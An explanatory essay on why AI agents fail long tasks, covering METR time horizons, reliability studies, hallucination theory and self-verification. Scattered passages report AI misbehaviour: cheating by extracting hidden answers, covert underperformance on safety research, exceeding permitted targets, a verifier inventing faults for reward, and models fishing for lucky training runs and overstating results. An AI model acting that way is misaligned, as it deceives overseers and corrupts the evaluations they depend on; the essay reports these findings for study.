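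The practical advice in *The Deterministic Horizon* is better supported than its diagnosis. The solver improved accuracy at every depth measured, so an agent that needs an exact result from many small steps should use a program to carry out those steps whenever it can.

### Newer models

Newer models can solve long puzzles when they have tools. In July 2026, the software company Quesma ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as agents on a puzzle game. Each solved 13 of 14 levels, with one run per model, according to Quesma's *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

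Errors still accumulate in longer computer tasks. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (November 2026) divides command-line tasks into six successive segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and 47% of its runs passed all six. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the weakest of the six models, the figures were 74% and 16%. The average is a geometric mean, so raising it to the sixth power always gives the overall success rate. The fit of these figures to p^L with L = 6 is therefore no evidence that errors are independent.

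The results for individual tasks suggest that failures are not spread at random. Of the 90 tasks that all six models attempted, 29 were not passed by any of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 47% of tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol 44% and GLM-5.3-Flash 17%. Random failures would have produced only about 13 tasks that no model passed, even if the other three models had pass rates as low as GLM-5.3-Flash's. Because failures cluster on particular tasks, an average error rate per step is a poor predictor of whether an agent will complete a given task.

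## How often agents fail at real tasks, and why

The most widely cited measurements of agents come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR sorts tasks by length, defined as the time a human expert takes to complete them. An AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed on half its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

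### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the 228 tasks that METR used until mid-2026, nearly all of them related to software. Engineers typically attempted each task about four times, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid times and used an expert's estimate instead. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each agent gets six independent runs per task, a program scores the results, and reviewers look for cheating. METR then fits a curve for each AI:

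ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. At the 50% horizon the odds are even, so the right-hand side is zero. At the 80% horizon the odds are four to one. β determines how fast p falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-4, from 2023, had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached nearly five hours in late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two and a half months later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on 20 November. According to The Information's account of the update, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

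Estimates of individual models' time horizons are imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because METR's older task set had few tasks hard enough to challenge the model. Estimates of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a systematic error in these times as large as the variation between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The rate of improvement is therefore better established than the horizons themselves.

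Grading can matter even more. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR warned that the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR graded runs with cheating.

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were only 27 minutes at 80% and about 4 hours 50 minutes at 50%. Horizons may be even shorter on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolated METR's trend to September 2026 using a general index of AI ability and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times Naam's central estimate for tasks inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google (about 9 minutes). Part of the gap may come from tasks that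 nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses.

### Paid projects and unfamiliar games

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as video production, architecture and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the original freelancer more than 11 hours. An agent succeeded if human evaluators judged that a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on six of the projects, or 2.5%.

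*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports a success rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best agent's failure rate had fallen from 97.5% to 58.7% in 13 months. The choice of projects affects how models rank, though. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Opus 5.5 still leads Fable 5.2 on two other tests in which a judge evaluates finished work.

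ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading models scored below 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had already reported 99.9% for that model's predecessor. Scores depend partly on how many actions a player needs, so they are not strictly success rates, but the gap between the two setups shows how much the setup can contribute.

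### Running the same task again

An agent with an average success rate of 50% might succeed half the time on each task, or it might always succeed on half the tasks and never on the rest. In the first case, the user can try again, provided there is a way to check the result. Retrying doesn't help in the second case, so the user needs to know which tasks to avoid.

In METR's data, agents fail some tasks on every run and others on only some runs. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been an independent coin toss, all six would have had the same result on only one task in 32. Nguyen and Fithian therefore treat repeated runs of one AI on the same task as correlated in their statistical model.

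*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on two collections of agent tasks. It measured consistency separately from accuracy, and examined whether agents coped with small changes to a task, whether their failures were predictable and how much harm the failures did. It found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. A falling failure rate may therefore be less useful to a business than it looks if nobody can predict which attempts will fail.

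### The rates moved and the theorems did not

The theorems' limits stayed the same while these rates changed, both for a single pass and for models with written reasoning or tools. No developer of the models measured here has published a change that takes its models outside the class the theorems cover. The developers don't disclose the architectures of their newest models, so an unpublished change is possible, but the measurements can be explained without one.

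If a theorem proves that transformers must fail certain tasks, then every transformer fails them. The lowest failure rate that any transformer achieves on a set of tasks, with the same tools and token budget, is therefore the most that such a theorem could explain. On the Remote Labor Index, that maximum is now 58.7%. If Claude Fable 5.2 is a transformer and had resources comparable to those of the earlier agents, at least 38.8 of the 97.5 percentage points of failure in 2025 had some other cause. On ARC-AGI-3 in the adapted setup, such a theorem can't explain any of the failures.

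The maximum will probably keep falling as models improve. A bound could still explain some of the remaining failures, but someone would have to identify which tasks it rules out.

### How well does length predict failure?

The simplest model of long tasks treats an agent like a radioactive atom. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. This constant "hazard" is the accumulated-error formula with minutes in place of moves. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

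S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

A task twice as long as the horizon then has a 25% chance of success, and one three times as long has 12.5%. The 80% horizon is 0.32 T, and the 99% horizon is about T/70.

Ord's model, which assumes a constant hazard, predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, based on a 50% horizon (T) of 290 minutes. METR's estimate was 27 minutes. OpenAI's internal data also suggest that the model overestimates the 80% horizon. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Under a constant hazard, that rate would imply an 80% horizon of around 50 minutes, compared with Naam's figure of 12 minutes.

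In both cases, agents fail more often on short tasks than a constant hazard predicts, given how well they do on long ones. One explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose a fifth of the tasks at every length require a skill the agent lacks. Its success rate then can't exceed 80%, even on very short tasks.

The choice of curve strongly affects estimates of high reliability. Fitting METR's formula to the two figures for Claude Opus 4.5 gives β ≈ 0.41, so each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.5. Opus 4.5's 99% horizon is then about seven seconds by METR's formula, but about four minutes by Ord's model. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks and the result would depend too much on the method.

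Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of a task's length by estimating the shape of the relationship from data on 26 AIs. Difficulty rose almost in a straight line over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. With a constant hazard and a 50% horizon of 15 minutes, success would instead fall from 91% on 2-minute tasks to 25% on 30-minute tasks. Because of the flat stretch, going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

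The time a person needs for a task helps predict how often agents fail across tasks that take seconds to days, but it doesn't help much for a particular two-hour task. It is also a different quantity from the length of a circuit's input, so the success of METR's curve doesn't support using bounds that grow with input size to predict agent failures.

### Vague goals, missing tools and unfamiliar problems

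METR chose tasks that have clear instructions and that a program can score, and it acknowledges that most jobs are not like that. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for "messiness", which includes unclear goals and surroundings that change during the work. Agents did worse on the messier tasks.

Agents also fail more often under stricter grading. In a 2025 follow-up, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from large software projects. Its code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use as submitted, because it lacked things like documentation and adequate tests.

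METR's November 2026 update includes tasks that require judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a similar experiment on its own work, giving six models 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against Epoch's grading criteria (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real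 work?*, and again none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

The type of work can matter more than its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's researchers use coding agents. According to the figures Udinmwen reports from it, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. An average of the two rates would not accurately describe either kind of work.

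Tools, whose effect the earlier sections described, are the one predictor that expressivity theory also identifies.

The theory does not, however, account for familiarity. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was unlikely. The cipher and the required computation were the same, so no circuit bound can explain the difference.

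None of these studies compares all four predictors on the same tasks. Long tasks tend to be vaguer and less familiar, so part of the effect of length may be due to the other predictors.

### Causes, with counts

Kwa and colleagues also read through failed runs and assigned a cause to each. They compared a November 2023 version of GPT-4 with o1, a reasoning model from a year later:

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
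|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating actions that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

An expressivity bound could most plausibly explain the arithmetic and reasoning failures, which make up about a fifth of each column. Even a fifth is an overestimate, because ordinary arithmetic lies within TC0. The largest change is in repeated actions, which fell from 12 to 2. Half of o1's failures came from stopping too early. The sample is small, though, and o1 failed on different tasks from GPT-4, so the table doesn't show how often each kind of mistake occurs.

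Mazeika and colleagues sorted the reasons why evaluators rejected work on the Remote Labor Index. About 46% of the failures involved poor quality, 36% incomplete deliverables, 18% corrupt or unusable files and 15% inconsistencies, such as a house whose appearance changes from one view to the next. Some projects had several faults, so the figures add up to more than 100%. These categories describe what was wrong with the work, not what caused it, so a computational limit could in principle explain some of the failures, though a missing file or a truncated video is not a sign of one.

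Teams of agents can also fail because they are poorly organised. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) identified 14 kinds of failure in the records of several multi-agent systems in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. Slightly more than 40% of the failures came from how developers specified the task and the agents' roles, roughly a third from poor coordination, and a little over a fifth from inadequate checking of the results. The most common fault was repeating completed steps. A more powerful network might handle a bad specification better, but a theorem about circuits doesn't cover how developers specify the task.

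Agents sometimes fail at tasks the model can do. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks that appeared to be part of safety research, compared with about 16% in matched tasks that appeared to be research on making models more capable. The model did not disclose that it was making less effort. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap. OpenAI linked the gap to GPT-6 Astra's ethical doubts and found that it grew during reinforcement learning, but did not establish the exact cause. The network's design was the same for both sets of tasks, so a limit on what that design can compute does not explain the gap.

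Overstepping instructions is another example. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. A buyer who counted these cases as failures would have seen a large improvement, for reasons unrelated to circuit depth.

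### Why models guess

Hallucination, the production of confident false statements, has its own mathematical theory. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025), the OpenAI paper behind the earlier birthday example, shows that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them.

Every plausible answer is either valid or an error. A language model can be tested on telling the two apart. Half the test items are valid answers, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half are errors, drawn uniformly at random. The model can classify an answer as valid if it assigns that answer a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors.

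The model can make two kinds of mistake on the test, and both have consequences when it writes:

- It may label errors as valid. If it does this for a share f of all errors, each of them has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model produces one of them with a probability of at least f.
- It may label valid answers as errors. The model then gives them too little probability. If its probabilities match the training data overall, it must give the missing probability to other unlikely answers, and when valid answers are few, most of it goes to errors.

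Adding up the two kinds gives

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid answers and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training data. If a model gets 10% of the test wrong, and the last two terms are small, at least about 20% of its answers will be false.

The argument uses only the probabilities that the model assigns, so it would apply equally to a recurrent network or an enormous table.

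Training after the first stage could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. These tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points more on average than "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold c, and deducting c/(1 − c) points for each wrong answer. If c is 90%, the deduction is nine points, so a guess with an 80% chance of being right loses one point on average.

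OpenAI's announcement of the paper showed how much this matters by comparing two models on a test of obscure facts. o4-mini answered nearly every question and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. It gave about a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini and almost as many correct ones.

Expressivity plays a small part in this theory. If no network of a given design can do well on the test, every network of that design will produce errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that uses only the previous two words, and so cannot choose correctly between "his" and "her" when the deciding word comes earlier. Deriving a failure rate for transformers this way would require knowing the lowest average error that any transformer can achieve on the questions people ask, which the circuit bounds do not provide.

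False statements may no longer be the main problem for the newest models. After using Claude Fable 5.2 extensively, Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations.

### What the bounds might still explain

The bounds are most relevant when a model has no tools and must answer without writing out its reasoning. Redwood Research estimated that GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes under those conditions, while Claude Opus 4.6, an agent released a few months earlier, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The difference is in the direction the theorems predict, but the ratio means little because the two figures come from different models and tasks.

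Even here, depth may not be the obstacle. Kalai and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-V3, when told to give only a number, repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base network, spelled the word out and counted correctly. In theory, a model can easily count letters in a single pass. DeepSeek-V3 probably failed because it receives the word as a few tokens rather than eight letters, a difficulty that spelling the word out removes.

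An expressivity bound might also explain a floor, meaning a share of failures that remains however much training improves. Some floors do exist, but they aren't all specific to transformers. If current encryption is secure, an agent that has to decrypt messages without the key will almost always fail, and so will any other computer. A transformer-specific floor would consist of tasks that transformers fail but other systems can do with the same resources. No measurement has yet isolated such a floor.

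To look for such a floor, an evaluator could vary the number of sequential steps a task requires while keeping the input length, the familiarity of the material and the clarity of the goal the same. Each model would attempt the tasks with and without written reasoning and tools. If failures rose with the number of steps only when the model had to answer immediately, and still did after further training, the depth limit would be a good explanation. Published failure counts cannot settle this, because they record what went wrong but not how many sequential steps each task needed.

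## Can language models check their own work?

An agent that fails half its attempts can still be useful if something reliably picks out the successful ones. The easiest checker to use is the model itself, or a similar one. No theorem about transformers supports the claim that agents cannot verify agents' work, so only measurements can show how well they do it. Complexity theory does help identify which claims take little computation to check and which take a lot.

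### Checking an answer, and checking that no better one exists

Suppose someone has to colour the points of a network so that no link joins two points of the same colour. Checking a proposed colouring of a network with 1,000 links takes 1,000 comparisons, one for each link. A valid colouring with three colours is a certificate for the claim that three colours are enough, meaning that a checker can use it to confirm the claim with less work than it takes to find such a colouring.

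The claim that three colours are not enough is harder to check, as is the claim that no shorter delivery route exists. A group of four points that are all linked to one another proves that a network needs more than three colours, but some networks need four without containing such a group. No known kind of proof is short for every network that needs more than three colours, and most theorists believe none exists.

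Checking an answer may take less work than computing it again, even when recomputing is the obvious check. Rūsiņš Freivalds found such a shortcut for matrix multiplication in the 1970s. Suppose a solver claims that the product of two n × n matrices A and B is C. The checker sets each entry of a vector r to 0 or 1 by coin toss, then compares A(Br) with Cr. One round requires three matrix-vector products of n² multiplications each, or 3n² in total, while the schoolbook method of computing AB takes n³.

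For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the solver's answer, C, has 51 instead of 50. With r = (0, 1), the checker gets A(Br) = (22, 50) and Cr = (22, 51), which exposes the error. With r = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43), so the checker misses the error.

A wrong product passes each round with probability at most one half. If C is wrong, then D = AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. Switching r_j between 0 and 1 changes the i-th entry of Dr by D_ij, so at most one of the two settings can make it zero. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, 20 rounds take about 6 × 10^7 multiplications, compared with 10^9 for the schoolbook method. A wrong product passes all 20 with probability at most 2^−20, less than one in a million. This worst-case guarantee holds even if an adversary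 designed the false product to pass, provided the adversary can't predict the coin tosses.

Interactive proofs extend this idea to much harder claims. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced them in 1985. The checker has limited time, while the prover has unlimited computing power but may lie. Around 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff, Noam Nisan and Adi Shamir showed that such a checker can verify the answer to any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, including whether a network has no three-colouring. The checker turns the claim into one about the sum of a polynomial over all 2^n ways of setting n variables to 0 or 1. The prover sends a polynomial s(x), which should be the sum over every variable except the first. The checker confirms that s(0) + s(1) equals the claimed total, picks a random number a, and asks the prover to justify s(a),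 which is a sum over one variable fewer. They repeat this until no variables remain, and the checker then evaluates the original polynomial once to test the last value. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a prover that starts with a false total almost always has to keep defending false values until the checker finds the lie. A checker can therefore be far weaker than the solver. But the prover may need exponential time, the claim has to be mathematically exact, and a language model that only reads another model's answer is not following such a protocol.

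### GPT-4 as its own checker

Models from 2023 were poor at reviewing their own reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, without any hint about whether they had been right. On school-level word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

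Some earlier papers that reported successful self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising its answer. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7%. But this isn't self-correction, because anyone who can keep guessing on a multiple-choice test until they are right will do well.

A review has little to gain when most answers are already right. If p is the share of right answers before the review, and the review repairs a share f of the wrong answers and spoils a share g of the right ones, accuracy changes by

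(1 − p)·f − p·g

If a model's initial accuracy is p = 95.5%, a review that corrects half of all errors raises accuracy by only 2.25 percentage points, and the gain disappears if the review also makes 2.4% of the right answers wrong.

The harm also depended on the wording of the request. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its accuracy on the word problems fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in 200. The finding that reviewing didn't help these models is therefore more robust than the finding that it hurt them. Letting copies of a model debate raised accuracy, but a simple vote raised it more. GPT-3.5 got 76.7% of the word problems right with a single answer. Three copies that debated for two rounds, producing nine responses in total, got 83.0%, while taking the most common of nine separate answers got 88.2%.

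In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 on puzzles whose answers a program can check exactly. Game of 24 requires combining four numbers into an expression equal to 24. Blocksworld requires a plan to restack blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with misleading names for the actions. GPT-4 proposed an answer, and either GPT-4 itself or the program checked it. If the checker rejected the answer, GPT-4 tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In another test, GPT-4 made up to 25 attempts without feedback, and the program picked out any correct answer.

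| Puzzle | One answer | GPT-4 as checker | Program as checker | 25 attempts, program picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 14% |

Self-checking helped only in Blocksworld. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions, often citing links that did not exist. It judged 72.4% of the 500 colourings correctly, but a checker that rejected all of them would have scored 76.4%, because 382 were wrong.

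Expressivity bounds don't explain these failures, because GPT-4 failed at checks that are easy in theory. A circuit can check a colouring by comparing the two colours on every link in parallel, so the task lies within AC0. The two versions of Blocksworld are even clearer evidence, since they require the same computation, but GPT-4 wrongly rejected about 15% of correct plans in the ordinary version and 97% in the version with misleading names. Stechly and colleagues argue that the complexity of a task should be largely irrelevant to a model that works by approximate retrieval, though GPT-4 may not work that way.

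### Training a model to find faults

Research since then has mostly found that models are better at checking answers than at producing them. This is usually called the "generation-verification gap", and *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that the term covers several things. For facts, the gap is the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list. For computations, it comes from the difference between solving and checking discussed above. The paper calls solving "provably harder" for many problems, but nobody has proved this for the NP-complete ones. For matters of taste, such as the quality of a story, there is no objective measure of either ability.

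The gap can also close or reverse when the checking task changes. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) distinguishes judging a given solution from listing every acceptable solution in advance. Listing is itself a form of generation, and models produce lists that omit solutions with no sign that they are incomplete. The paper also discusses an earlier study in which models were better at writing test oracles (statements of what a program should output) than at recognising which oracles were correct. An agent that writes tests for its own code may therefore miss the same cases in the tests as in the code.

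In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed evidence that training can fix poor self-checking. When they asked a model to assess a mathematical proof it had just written in ordinary language, it tended to rate the proof correct even where a separate model they had trained as a verifier easily found flaws.

To train the verifier, they had mathematicians grade proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), and rewarded it for predicting the grade. But the verifier could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade and inventing the faults. So they trained a second model to check whether the faults were real, and made its score part of the reward. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as scored by this second model, then rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

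Finally, they taught the proof writer to grade itself. Its reward, leaving aside a check on format, was

0.76 × (grade of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

where the self-assessment loses value as its grade departs from the verifier's. A flawed proof with a grade of 0 earns nothing if the model calls it perfect, but 0.24 if the model accurately describes what is wrong. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. Admitting an error therefore pays better than hiding it, and fixing it pays best.

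The trained model wrote and checked its own proofs. On hard problems, it started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks or it had completed 16 rounds. Human experts then graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. When it did not fully solve a problem, it could usually identify the real faults in its proofs.

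The training changed the network's weights but not its architecture, so an expressivity bound cannot explain why the model missed its own errors before. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports the same kind of improvement in much smaller models, which also became better at checking other models' solutions. Both results concern reasoning problems with fairly clear standards of correctness. Shao and colleagues also needed experts to grade the first proofs, and no such grades exist for many of the jobs people give to agents.

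### Errors that solver and checker share

Passing 64 checks is strong evidence only if the checks don't tend to miss the same flaws. If each check had a 90% chance of missing a certain flaw, independently of the others, all 64 would miss it only about once in 850 cases. But if the model misses the flaw because it has learned something wrong, later checks are likely to miss it for the same reason.

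For two judges who answer yes-or-no questions, the size of this effect is easy to calculate. If they are wrong with probabilities e₁ and e₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ·√(e₁(1 − e₁)·e₂(1 − e₂))

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the correlation ρ for models that had to pick the better of two answers. ρ averaged 0.42 for leading models from different companies and was 0.07 for pairs of one leading model and one open-weight model. The table combines these correlations with invented error rates for the judges, including 10% for the first judge.

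| Second judge | Correlation | Share of questions on which they agree | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong 10% of the time, independent errors | 0 | 82% | 1.2% |
| Wrong 10% of the time, another leading model | 0.42 | 90% | 5.3% |
| Wrong 10% of the time, open-weight model | 0.07 | 83% | 2.0% |
| Wrong 20% of the time, open-weight model | 0.07 | 76% | 3.8% |

When two judges make independent errors, accepting only the answers they agree on cuts the error rate from 10% to 1.2%. When their errors have a correlation of 0.42, the rate falls only to 5.3%. In this example, a checker that makes twice as many mistakes, but makes them independently, is a better choice than the correlated one. However, it disagrees with the first judge more often, and someone has to settle those cases.

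Getting the second opinion from another company's model made almost no difference in that study, since the correlation among Google's Gemini models was 0.40. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, reports that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or base architecture, and also when they are individually more accurate. If that last trend continues, better models will make fewer mistakes but will be less useful for catching each other's.

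Similar training data is a more likely cause of the errors models share than the limits of the transformer, though *Agreement Overstates Evidence* does not identify a cause. Open-weight models are transformers too, so a limit of the design should make them fail on the same questions as the leading models, but the correlation between the two groups' errors is only 0.07.

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions about the Colombian legal system. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote got 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

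Some of the errors that models appear to share may be faults in the answer key. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated judge and found correlated errors there too. The possible reasons it lists include disagreement among the human raters, shared training, and unwritten conventions.

### Proofs that a program can check

The surest way to avoid shared errors is to use a checker that is not a language model. In mathematics, people or AI systems can write a proof in Lean, a programming language. A program called the kernel can then check every step, regardless of how the proof was found.

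On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line per second without a break. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and that a checking program independent of Lean's own accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

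A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' statement *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled the proof, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted it. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. There was reason to use several checkers, because Lean had recently had a bug of the kind that could let a false proof through, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean.

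Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that this statement is the one they meant. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would do no harm, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, Lean would accept a one-line proof.

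For the Riemann hypothesis, people had done this part in advance. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement of it as part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, more than a year before the proof existed. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, and the Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement.

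Lean gives less assurance about other AI-written proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily think so. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups. The definitions behind the statement alone take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully.

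### Research results without a formal check

Most work that people give to agents has no formal statement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. Each model had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

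GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after adjustments for slower training and for gains outside the task's scope. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both write-ups overstated the results because the models had repeated almost identical training runs, which vary by chance, and reported the good ones. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true value. Claude Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out.

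Better checking ability would not have prevented this, because the transcripts show that both models had identified the problem and carried on anyway. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The DeepSeek training rewarded honest self-assessment because a verifier could judge it, but here Owen and Bye had to review every result themselves.

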